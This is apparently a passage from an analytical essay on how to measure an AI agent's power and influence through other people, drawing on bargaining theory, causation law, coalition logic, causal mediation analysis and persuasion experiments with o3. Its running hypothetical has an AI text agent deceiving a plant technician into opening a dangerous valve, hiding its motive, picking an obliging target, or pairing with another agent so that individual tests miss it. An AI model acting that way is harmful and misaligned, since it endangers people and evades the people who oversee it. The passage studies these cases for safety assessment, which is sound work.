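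The prices in the three markets follow from similar information. To show that a seller with two buyers gets 100, we need to know only who has the item, what it is worth to each person, and who can deal with whom. The even split between one seller and one buyer comes from their patience, as a theorem by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows. If each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ<sub>S</sub> for the seller and δ<sub>B</sub> for the buyer, and the seller makes the first offer, the seller's share is

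(1 − δ<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>S</sub>δ<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose δ<sub>S</sub> is 0.9. The seller gets 71 from an impatient buyer (δ<sub>B</sub> = 0.8), 53 from an equally patient one, and 34 from a more patient one (δ<sub>B</sub> = 0.95). The seller's share depends heavily on the buyer, but it follows from two numbers, each of which describes one person. Similarly, whether you are the tallest person in a room depends on other people's heights, but you can work it out from everyone's heights without any further fact about the relations between them.

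The relational component is separate only in an account that describes a single agent. Most of it can be derived from the capabilities, knowledge and values of all the agents involved.

The difficult cases involve rules and customs. If the seller can make one final offer and the buyer can only accept or refuse, in theory the seller gets the whole 100, even with a single buyer. But Wolitzky reports that in experiments like this, splits are often close to even, and people typically reject proposals more lopsided than 70 to 30. We can treat the right to make a final offer as part of the seller's capability, and a buyer's willingness to lose money to punish greed as part of the buyer's values.

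Customs are harder to classify. Two towns could have the same goods, skills and tastes, yet the same item could sell for 40 in one and 60 in the other because that is what people in each town expect to pay. The referee's authority is similar, since a whistle stops play only if players expect each other to obey it. We can derive these relations from individual agents if we include their beliefs about each other's beliefs. But unlike knowledge of a pressure gauge, these beliefs are true only while enough people hold them.

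Dependence also explains some kinds of influence better than others. It explains trade well, because the other party acts in order to get something. It explains less well how a stranger can get the technician to open the valve by lying that the supervisor ordered it, since the technician may want nothing from the stranger. Defenders can say that the technician depends on the stranger's message for information, and that a technician who could telephone the supervisor would depend on it less. This reply is reasonable, but it makes "dependence" broad enough to cover any situation in which someone takes another person's word for something.

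Even if we keep a relational component for convenience, we can't add it to the others. Suppose an improvement raises the item's value to every buyer from 100 to 120, whoever sells it. The seller's gain rises by 10 in the market with one buyer, by 20 with two buyers, and not at all with a rival seller. Because the effect of the improvement depends on the market, we can't divide the seller's power into a fixed amount from the item and another from the relation. Multiplication works better here, since the seller gets the item's value times a share of 1/2, 1 or 0 in the three markets.

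Knowledge interacts with the relation in the same way. Finding out whether a second buyer exists can be worth 50 to the seller if one does, but is worth nothing otherwise.

Adding a relational component can also count the same thing twice. A measure such as POWER treats other agents as part of the environment, so the second buyer already raises the seller's score. If we raised the score again for the seller's strong position in the market, we would be counting that buyer twice. To avoid this, we would have to measure the seller's capability with no buyers, when all it has is an item it doesn't want.

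## The view that the outcome belongs to the agent who acts

According to a fourth view, the technician has the power to open the valve, and the text agent has only the power to send text. The other three views all give the text agent some credit for the open valve, which on this view repeats the mistake of counting the second buyer twice.

### One valve and four powers

This view rests on the technician's freedom to refuse. A technician who reads the argument about pressure can check the gauges, call the supervisor or ignore the message. If they open the valve, it is because they decided to. They could also have opened it without the text agent's message.

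Suppose an inspector lists everyone who can get the plant's only valve opened and gives each of them a point. The technician gets one for being able to open it. If the text agent gets one for being able to persuade the technician, then the supervisor should get one for being able to order the technician to do it, and so should a colleague whose advice the technician always takes. That makes four points, though only the technician can turn the valve. On this view, the other three points count the technician's power again, because all four would disappear if the technician resigned.

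### Free, deliberate and informed acts

Lawyers have worked out this view in the most detail. In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act) and say that it breaks the chain of causation.

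The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle in 2007 in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, about a man who supplied a drug to someone who injected it and died. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) sets out the Lords' reasoning. Asked when such a supplier is guilty of manslaughter, the Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." They quoted the lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that giving someone reasons to do something, or telling them that it will pay them or is their duty, may make them much more likely to do it but doesn't cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

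The principle has exceptions for children, for people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, deception and mistake. John Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* explains that when one person hypnotises, drugs or deceives another, the second can count as the first's "innocent agent". A criminal court then treats the first person as having acted directly, as if they had used a mechanism such as a spring-gun.

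A mechanism doesn't have to be reliable to be its user's instrument. Gardner's example is a gun with a bullet in only one of its six chambers. A free adult is not an instrument, even one who complies 99 times in 100.

Deception doesn't always make someone an innocent agent, as the case of Benjamin Field shows. Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. In 2015 Farquhar died after drinking whisky and taking a sedative. He knew he was drinking whisky, but didn't know that Field wanted it to kill him. A jury convicted Field of murder, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to help in an emergency.

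In April 2026 different judges of the Court of Appeal rejected the comparison and found the conviction unsafe. The swimmer relies on the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to rescue him. The judges added that the case would have been different if Field had secretly given him the sedative, because the whisky would then have been more dangerous than Farquhar knew. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* (2026). The court held that a supplier's secret intention to kill does not by itself make the decision to drink uninformed. Field now faces a retrial.

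### The four routes to the valve

Courts hold people and companies responsible, not software, so the law applies to the text agent only by analogy. With that caution, the four routes come out as follows:

| How the text agent gets the valve opened | Whose act it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sound argument about the pressure | The technician's | The technician decides freely and knows the relevant facts |
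| A lie that the supervisor has ordered it | The text agent's | The technician is an innocent agent |
| A payment | The technician's | The payer may still be liable under rules on complicity or inducement |
| A task assigned to the second AI agent | Unclear | It depends on whether the second agent counts as a person or a machine |

Payment needs separate rules because a paid technician is still free and informed. Gardner explains that if A pays B to kill someone, B is the principal and A is an accomplice, even if A is B's boss and more to blame. But there can be no accomplice without a crime. If opening the valve breaks only the technician's employment contract, the relevant wrong is inducing a breach of contract, which Gardner's *Moore on Complicity and Causality* lists among the wrongs that involve causing something. A serious threat could change the result, because duress is one of the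 exceptions.

Under the rules for delegation, an employer can also be responsible for the wrongs of employees without contributing to them, and someone who owns, controls or supervises a machine can be responsible for what it does. Responsibility for what the second AI agent does would therefore fall first on the company that runs it, not on the text agent that gave it the job. But criminal courts distinguish direct from indirect causes only when a human being acts in between. If the second agent is just a machine, opening the valve is the text agent's own act. The same problem arose in the guessing game when a camera replaced the helper.

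After the Field ruling, the law also distinguishes between two text agents that are equally dangerous. Suppose both want to ruin the plant by getting the technician to open the valve, and both may succeed equally often. One lies about the supervisor, while the other reports real gauge readings and hides its motive. If the readings give the technician an accurate picture of the danger, the decision is informed and the outcome belongs to the technician.

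### When choices are predictable

Hart and Honoré's principle has some support from psychology. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experiments about how people select causes and concludes that Hart and Honoré were right to emphasise abnormal events and human choices. The experiments are evidence about which cause people name when several contributed, so they don't show that the others contributed nothing.

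Courts do not always follow the principle either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, cites the case of a police officer who shot at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The officer fired deliberately, but this didn't break the chain of causation between the suspect and the death. In another case, a victim's considered refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds didn't break the chain.

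The article prefers the approach of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the more "expectable" a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if it is voluntary. Feinberg also held that if a slight stimulus is enough to set the behaviour off, most of the explanation lies in the person who acts.

These two considerations conflict for a technician who complies 99 times in 100. The technician's compliance is highly predictable, which connects the open valve to the text agent. But the technician complies after one polite message, which suggests that their own readiness explains most of what happened. According to the article, people who consciously exploit someone's inclinations remain responsible, however easily that person gives in. A text agent that chose this technician for being obliging would therefore share responsibility for the outcome. Feinberg's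 approach fits the cases better than a strict rule does, but it gives up the idea that an outcome belongs to only one agent.

### What an agent can guarantee

Coalition logic, a mathematical language for describing what groups can achieve in games, offers a formal counterpart to the fourth view. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, builds it on a concept from social choice theory called alpha-effectivity. A coalition, which can be a single agent, is effective for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result will be in that set. In symbols, coalition *C* is effective for the set *X* if

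∃σ<sub>*C*</sub> ∀σ<sub>−*C*</sub>: *o*(σ<sub>*C*</sub>, σ<sub>−*C*</sub>) ∈ *X*

Here σ<sub>*C*</sub> is a joint strategy for the coalition, σ<sub>−*C*</sub> is a joint strategy for everyone else, and *o* is the outcome the two produce. The formula means that the coalition has a strategy that leads to an outcome in *X* whatever the others do.

In a simple version of the valve case, the text agent either sends a request or stays silent, and the technician either opens the valve or leaves it shut:

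| Coalition | Can guarantee that the request is sent | Can guarantee that the valve opens | Can guarantee that it stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text agent | Yes | No | No |
| Technician | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The text agent is effective only for its own text. The pair is effective for opening the valve, but so is the technician alone, so the text agent adds nothing to the pair's power over the valve. If the valve needed a code that only the text agent knew, the text agent would add something, because the two could guarantee an open valve together but neither could alone.

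The definition doesn't depend on how often the technician complies. If the technician follows either message 99 times in 100, the text agent has 0.92 bits of empowerment over the valve, out of a possible 1, but it still can't guarantee anything about the valve. The same is true if the technician has never refused a request, as long as refusing is one of their options. Here too, the result depends on the agent boundary. If we instead treat the technician as part of the environment, with a fixed habit of obeying, the text agent becomes effective for opening the valve.

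Coalition logic also makes the complaint about double counting precise. The technician can guarantee that the valve stays shut. Suppose the text agent could guarantee that it opens. If both carried out their strategies, the valve would be both open and shut, which is impossible. The same argument works with open and shut reversed, so when one agent fully controls the valve, no other agent can guarantee either outcome.

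This proof assumes that agents are independent, meaning that each can carry out its strategy whatever the others choose. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) develops a version of the logic without that assumption. Independence would fail if the text agent could send a command that made it impossible for the technician to touch the wheel, but it holds when the text agent only persuades the technician, who can still refuse.

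But even guaranteed power can be shared. If two technicians each have a wheel that opens the same valve, each can guarantee that it opens, but neither can guarantee that it stays shut, so the inspector's list would again have more points than valves.

### Guarantees and forecasts

Knowing what an agent can guarantee is useful for safety, because it shows what other people cannot prevent. As long as the technician controls the valve, the technician can always stop the text agent by refusing. If a motor replaced the technician, there might be nobody left to refuse. A safety engineer would have good reason to prefer the technician, even if the valve opened equally often in both cases.

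But the definition is so strict that the technician can lack power too. Suppose a colleague is strong enough to hold the wheel still but would never do so. The technician can no longer guarantee that the valve will open, although it opens every time they turn the wheel. No single agent is then effective for opening it, even though the view was meant to attribute the outcome to the technician.

A risk assessor also has to estimate what will probably happen. Suppose the text agent writes to 100 technicians at different plants, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of complying. The chance that at least one valve opens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. Every technician is free to refuse, and the text agent can't guarantee that any valve will open. But an assessor who put its power at zero for that reason would miss an almost certain event that blocking the messages would very probably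 prevent.

Defenders can reply that their view is about responsibility, which is a separate question from prediction. Williams would probably have agreed. *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes his remark that the doctrine is not "a scientific theory about the universe", and he accepted that researchers can study the causes of human behaviour. The Lords likewise said in *Kennedy* that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept".

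The reply is sound, but it means the view can't settle how to measure power. To measure an agent's power, we have to predict what would happen if it acted in different ways. For that, we need to know how likely the technician is to comply, but not who would be to blame. Blame matters to the prediction only if it changes behaviour, for example by making technicians check requests more carefully.

The double-counting objection doesn't show that the text agent has no power, though it is right about adding scores. Gardner questions the assumption that one person's causal contribution must reduce another's. If A gets B to pull a trigger, B contributes just as much to the death as if A didn't exist. Common-law courts normally hold everyone who contributed substantially to an injury liable for all the damages, though the victim can collect the full amount only once.

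The inspector can likewise say truthfully that four agents can each get the valve opened, but would be wrong to add up these abilities and conclude that the plant contains four separate powers to open it. If the technician resigned, the other three would lose their ability, but this shows only that they depended on the technician, as a robot arm depends on the workers who keep its electricity on.

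## Whether an effect can be divided between other agents and the environment

The plant's inspector could list four agents able to get the valve opened but couldn't add their abilities together. A separate score for influence through others has a similar problem. Suppose an AI agent can release a valve's electronic lock and can also prompt the technician to turn the wheel. Scoring its influence through the technician separately is useful only if we can isolate the mediated effect, the part of an action's effect that comes about through other agents' later actions. Otherwise, we could count the same open valve twice.

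### Natural direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call the study of such divisions causal mediation analysis. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland with a formal definition, and illustrates it by asking how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attack risk does not operate through high blood pressure.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), Pearl adopts their definition and uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. To find the drug's natural direct effect, we would give a patient the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find its natural indirect effect, we would withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they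 would have taken with the drug.

Pearl also applies these ideas to influence on other agents. A firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, since the competitor won't react to a decision it doesn't know about. A firm considering a bluff needs to know the natural indirect effect, because the competitor will react to a decision the firm never carried out.

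Suppose a firm earns 100 a year. If it builds a factory openly, its competitor leaves the market and the firm earns 150. If it builds in secret, the competitor stays and the firm earns 120. If it only pretends to build, the competitor leaves and the firm earns 115. The total effect of building openly is 50, but the direct effect is 20 and the indirect effect is 15. The other 15 comes from having both a new factory and no competitor, which happens only when the firm builds openly.

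Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total if we measure whichever we count second with the other already in place. If we count the direct effect first, the factory contributes 20 and the competitor's departure then adds 30. If we count the indirect effect first, the departure contributes 15 and the factory then adds 35. Both sums are 50, but the departure contributes twice as much in the first order as in the second. The two orders agree in linear models, where each effect is the same size whatever else happens.

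### Agent-specific and state-specific effects

The competitor reacts only once, whereas AI agents often work in settings where several agents keep reacting to each other. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend Pearl's approach to these settings. They take a recorded episode and work out how its outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently at one step:

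1. They infer which chance events could have produced the record, and keep those events the same in every rerun.
2. They change the action and let everything else follow. The resulting change in the outcome is the total counterfactual effect.
3. They restore the original action, so that its alternative has no direct impact on the environment, but make every agent act from then on as it would have acted after the alternative. The change from the recorded outcome is the total agent-specific effect.
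4. They use the alternative action but hold all later actions to those in the record. The change from the recorded outcome is the state-specific effect, because the action can now make a difference only through the environment.

Let *Y*(*d*,*r*) be the expected outcome, where *d* is 1 if the alternative action's direct change to the environment takes place, and *r* is 1 if the agents react as they would to that action. The recorded outcome is *Y*(0,0).

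| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) |
| Agent-specific | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) |
| State-specific | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) |
| Reverse state-specific | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(1,1) |

The agent-specific and state-specific effects don't generally add up to the total effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the total equals the agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect, which is the change in the outcome when we undo the action's change to the environment but keep everyone's reactions to it. The proof takes one line because *Y*(0,1) cancels, so the theorem holds for any agents in any environment. It is therefore no evidence that effects divide naturally into these two parts.

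Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one episode the treatment fails, so *Y*(0,0) is 0. At step 10 the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success, so the total effect is 0.82. The agent-specific effect is 0.374. This is the chance of success if the patient had still been given ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had later acted as they would have after the override. Later decisions therefore account for 45.6 per cent of the total effect, and the remaining 0.446, or 54.4 per cent, comes through the patient's state.

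The 0.446 is *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1), so it may include an effect that the vasopressors and the later decisions could achieve only together, as well as what the vasopressors would have achieved alone. To separate the two, we would need *Y*(1,0), the chance of success with the vasopressors followed by the original decisions.

### Dividing the credit among agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The agents' reactions are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each agent is credited with the average change its reaction makes. Suppose the chance of success rises by 0.1 if only the clinician reacts, by 0.2 if only the AI does, and by 0.5 if both do. The AI's reaction adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so the AI is credited with 0.3. The clinician is credited with the average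 of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2.

The two shares always add up to the agent-specific effect, and an agent that never adds to the effect gets a share of zero. Without such a rule, the sum of the separate effects can differ greatly from the combined effect. In the sepsis simulations, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects was off by up to 95 per cent.

In the patient example, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should get 73.5 per cent of the blame if they couldn't have been expected to predict the AI's reactions. This implies that about 0.217 of the total effect of 0.82 runs through the AI's later decisions and about 0.157 through the clinician's own. The total agent-specific effect includes the later choices of the agent whose action we changed, here the clinician, so it overstates influence through others. It is 45.6 per cent of the total effect, but only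 26.5 per cent runs through the AI.

Another of their experiments is closer to the valve case. A language model, the planner, writes instructions for two software actors that fetch and deliver objects on a grid. When the researchers changed one instruction from "pick up pink" to "pick up green", the whole effect on the reward came through the agents, and the Shapley value assigned all of it to the actor that carried out the instruction. The state-specific effect was zero in both directions because the planner can't move anything itself.

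A text agent is in the same position as this planner. It affects the valve only through the technician or the second AI agent, so its mediated effect equals its total effect, and a separate component for the mediated effect would give the same number.

The method also treats obedience oddly, because an obedient agent's share of the effect depends on what happens when it does nothing. Triantafyllou and colleagues took 600 failed sepsis episodes and collected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they changed the AI's action, the clinician's share of the effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. The AI's treatment goes ahead unless the clinician objects, so a fully trusting clinician does nothing whatever the AI recommends. The actor on the grid was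 also trained to obey, but it gets all the credit because nothing happens unless it moves.

By the same reasoning, a perfectly obedient technician would get all the credit for an open valve if they had to turn the wheel, and none if the valve opened automatically unless they objected. The division of credit depends on how we set up the model, as the agent boundary does.

### When both routes are needed, or either is enough

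Suppose that when the AI agent releases the lock, a light comes on that prompts the technician to turn the wheel. By default, the agent does nothing, the technician leaves the wheel alone and the valve stays shut. One valve opens only if the agent unlocks it and the technician turns the wheel. Another opens if either of them acts. With 1 for open and 0 for shut, the results are:

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
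|---|---|---|
| Neither the release nor the turn, *Y*(0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Release only, *Y*(1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Turn only, *Y*(0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both, *Y*(1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the effects of each route alone | 0 | 2 |
| Technician's credit if we count the technician first | 0 | 1 |
| Technician's credit if we count the technician last | 1 | 0 |

When both routes are needed, neither has an effect alone. The theorem counts the agents' reactions first, so the agent-specific effect is 0, the reverse state-specific effect is −1, and all the credit goes to the release of the lock. If we reverse the order, the state-specific effect is 0 and the technician gets all the credit. When either route is enough, reversing the order moves all the credit from the technician to the release of the lock.

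We already know all four outcomes with certainty, so better measurement wouldn't help. Pearl describes a real-world version of the first valve in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, even though the patient recovers when given it.

We could average the two orders and give each route half the credit, but this would hide an important difference between the valves. If the technician stopped responding to the light, the first valve would stay shut, but the second would still open.

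Methods that assume contributions add up have the same weakness. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) train teams of language models that act in a fixed order and share one reward. They split each model's credit into a direct effect and an effect on the models that act after it. To do so, they approximate the reward by a sum of separate contributions, and call the resulting clean split "an artifact of additivity". A least-squares fit of such a sum to the four outcomes gives each route a contribution of 0.5 for both valves, so it can't distinguish the valves. Deshmukh and colleagues also extend their model with terms for pairs of agents, which can represent such combinations.

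A more informative approach is to report the combination separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* reviews a scheme by VanderWeele that includes a "mediated interaction", which in the notation used here is

*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(1,0) + *Y*(0,0)

This joint part is 1 for the first valve, −1 for the second and 15 for the firm with the factory. If we add it to the effect of each route alone, we get the total in every case, and the order no longer matters. However, the joint part belongs to neither route, so the scheme does not divide it between them.

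### What the data can't establish

For real people, we usually can't observe all four outcomes. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, explains that we would have to test the same patients twice, but once we have treated someone to see how much aspirin they take, we can't go back and observe them untreated. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for teams of agents. If the outcome comes more than one step after the action, even experiments can't determine an agent-specific effect without further assumptions.

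Suppose we send technicians either a blunt message or a polite one, chosen at random, and half of those who receive each message comply. We can't tell from these results whether a technician who refused a blunt message would have complied with a polite one. They would have refused both if the same half of the technicians comply with either message, but they would have complied with the polite one if the people who refuse blunt messages are exactly those who comply with polite ones.

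Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming noise monotonicity. Each event or decision has a hidden number that represents chance, and its possible results have a fixed ranking. In any given circumstances, a higher number never leads to a lower-ranked result. If complying ranks above refusing, the same technicians comply with both messages, so the polite message would have failed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead assumes that a new decision is drawn at random whenever the circumstances differ from the record. Under this assumption, the polite message would have worked half the time.

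Data alone can't show that noise monotonicity is true. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with this property can reproduce the observed probabilities of any decision process of the kind they study. In a simulation where they knew the correct answers, some wrong rankings caused large errors. Their conclusions about sepsis held under five other randomly chosen sets of rankings, though this is better evidence about the simulator than about human technicians.

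With software agents, we can often repeat the test. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method that restores the exact situation before an action, replaces the action and lets the agent continue five times. The method compares these runs with five placebo runs that put back the original action, since an agent may behave differently by chance. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reviews a similar method, C3, which fixes the history up to some point, samples other messages one agent could have sent and measures their effects on the team's success. The paper warns that hidden information, irreversible operations and changes in outside services can make an accurate replay impossible.

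Asking a language model to predict the result of a replay takes fewer resources than running it, but the predictions are unreliable. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, removed agents from teams working on PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, and compared the results with language models' predictions. The predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, usually by predicting success when the team failed.

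For people, a better option is to split the action into parts. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of a cigarette, which can be treated as nicotine plus everything else. At the plant, we could randomly choose whether to release the lock, switch on the light, do both, or do neither. Each technician would face only one of these situations, and we could estimate the average outcome in each situation without knowing what any individual would have done in another.

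This works only if the light affects nothing but the technician and the lock affects nothing but the valve. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) shows that when such conditions fail, splitting an action can miss part of the indirect effect. For example, releasing the lock might make a pressure gauge jump, and the technician might react to the gauge. Some actions are also hard to split. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) discusses a knee operation that affects quality of life partly by changing how fast the patient walks. Every realistic component of the operation probably affects walking speed.

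Even perfect estimates would describe only one action in one episode, whereas power is what an agent could do in many situations. The sepsis averages don't describe a typical decision either, because they cover only failed episodes and actions that would almost certainly have saved the patient. To measure power, we would have to average over many actions and situations and choose a weight for each, as POWER does with goals.

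*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers whole strategies instead of single actions. Its measure of a group's contribution to a bad outcome assumes that everyone outside the group tries to prevent that outcome, so the measure is closer to what the group can guarantee than to what will probably happen.

### Solo, mediated and coupled influence

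So far, we have started from the default and added one route at a time. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, start from what everyone actually did and take actions away. They study robots and pedestrians who move at the same time on a grid. A group influences another agent if that agent has fewer feasible moves than it would have had if the group had stayed still. Roughly, the amount of influence is

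(*n*<sub>still</sub> − *n*<sub>actual</sub>)/*n*<sub>still</sub>

where each *n* is the number of moves available to the affected agent. George and colleagues distinguish three basic types:

- An agent has solo influence if it reduces the other's options by itself.
- An agent has mediated influence if it has no effect by itself but adds to the effect of others who already have some.
- Agents have coupled influence if none has any effect alone but they do have one together.

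In the paper's main example, a robot and a pedestrian each block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would have blocked both moves anyway, so neither has any influence alone, and their influence is coupled.

"Mediated" has a different meaning here than in mediation analysis. We can see the effect of an agent with mediated influence only when we also remove another agent's action. The first agent doesn't change the other agent's decision, because everyone moves at once.

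The same test applied to the two valves gives the reverse of the results in the table. When both actions are needed, removing either one leaves the valve shut, so the AI agent and the technician each have solo influence and their effects add up to 2. When either action is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so their separate effects add up to 0 and their influence is coupled.

Testing AI agents one at a time could therefore miss much of their influence. In the robot example, testing agents individually showed that the robot influenced three of the seven pedestrians, while testing groups showed that it influenced all seven. If two AI agents both tell the technician that the supervisor has ordered the valve open, and one lie would have been enough, each agent scores zero when tested individually.

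### Measuring the joint part

For agents that can act both directly and through others, how useful a separate component is depends on how large the joint part usually is. To find out, researchers could estimate all four outcomes for many actions, using replays for software agents and randomly assigning parts of the actions for people. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) points out that a later randomised experiment can, in principle, falsify some of the assumptions behind such a split.

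If the joint part is usually close to zero, the order of counting will hardly matter, and the mediated effect can have its own score. If it is often large, more data will allow a more precise estimate of it but won't determine which route to credit it to. When Triantafyllou and colleagues forced an actor on the grid to take the green object, the agent-specific and state-specific effects did not add up to the total, so the joint part was not zero in that example.

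The result would also have to hold under different defaults. Lu and colleagues found that in teams with a central coordinator, removing agents concentrated the credit on a few of them, while giving agents a different underlying model spread it more evenly. If the technician's share of the credit changes as much when we compare the AI agent with a weaker agent instead of with no agent, a separate score for its influence will mean little unless the default is reported with it.

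## Whether influence depends on an accurate model of the people influenced

If influence is a form of knowledge, an agent should succeed more often at influencing people it understands better. Researchers can test this by varying what an agent knows about people and counting how often those people do what it wants. They don't need to decide how to divide the credit for an outcome to run this test.

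### A game of selective disclosure

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, ran three experiments of this kind to measure "planning theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want and to plan how to change it. In their game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A, but the target knows only five and starts out preferring C.

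The persuader can't win by staying silent, or by telling the target everything, because a fully informed target would choose B. The target chooses A only if it learns two particular facts without learning two others. Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither harmful fact. The bracket is the chance of revealing both useful facts, given that neither harmful fact is revealed. The product is highest, at about 7.5 per cent, when *n* is 6.

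In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and which attributes it likes. In the other version, the persuader has to ask or guess. The persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the targets differed between the experiments:

- A rational bot chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and it ignored everything except facts about the proposals.
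- Human role-players also had assigned values, and earned a bonus if they chose the proposal that best suited those values.
- Other people chose according to their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

The table gives the persuader's success rate, with the number of games in brackets. The figures for people facing the bot come from an earlier study with the same game, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*

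| Target | Persuader | Knowledge and values shown | Knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 65% (about 200) | 6% (about 200) |
| Rational bot | People | 22% (199) | 29% (202) |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 66% (35) | 51% (43) |
| Person with assigned values | People | 35% (62) | 34% (44) |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 94% (18) | 43% (23) |
| Person with their own values | People | 54% (48) | 37% (57) |

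The results with the bot are good evidence for the knowledge view, at least for o3. The model could send the same messages in both versions, but its success rose more than tenfold when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. People gained nothing from the same information, and seem to have had trouble working out which facts to reveal even when they had it.

When the targets were human role-players, o3 no longer needed to be shown what they knew and wanted. It persuaded 51 per cent of them without that information, which was far above chance and not significantly below the 66 per cent it persuaded when it had the information. Human persuaders managed 34 per cent when the information was hidden, but the difference from o3 was not significant (*p* = 0.10). When the information was shown, o3's lead over human persuaders was significant, even after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter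 standard when researchers test several hypotheses at once.

The third experiment is much weaker evidence. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't match the target's values. This removed 224 games and left only 18 in which o3 could see a real person's preferences, so the figure of 94 per cent means 17 successes. Two of the headline results do not survive the Holm correction:

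- The finding that o3 gained more than people from seeing the target's preferences goes from *p* = 0.043 to 0.129.
- The lead of o3 over people in the shown version goes from *p* = 0.013 to 0.051, although it is clearly significant if the excluded games are put back.

The exclusions affect other results too. The gap between 43 and 94 per cent for o3 remains significant after the correction, but not when the excluded games are included. Including them also gives o3 a significant lead over people in the hidden version. The only result that holds throughout is that both o3 and people persuaded human targets more often than chance when they couldn't see the targets' preferences.

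### How o3 persuaded people it hadn't asked about

In the hidden version, o3 asked the bot an average of 4.7 questions per game about what the bot knew or valued. With human role-players, it asked only 0.4 such questions and revealed 4.4 facts. Human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and revealed 1.9 facts.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can influence people without planning around what those people think. To check this, they worked out what the rational bot would have chosen in each game if it had heard the same facts as the human target. In the hidden version, o3 would have won 2 per cent of those games with the bot, compared with the 51 per cent it won with human targets. It hardly ever found the combination of facts that the game was designed to require.

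Ties between proposals explain some of that gap. When two proposals suited the bot equally well, it kept whichever it had preferred first, while a person could switch to the persuader's favourite without doing worse by their assigned values. The role-players almost never made a choice that was worse for those values than the bot's, and in 19 per cent of games they made a better one. So o3 didn't generally succeed by getting people to act against the values they had been given.

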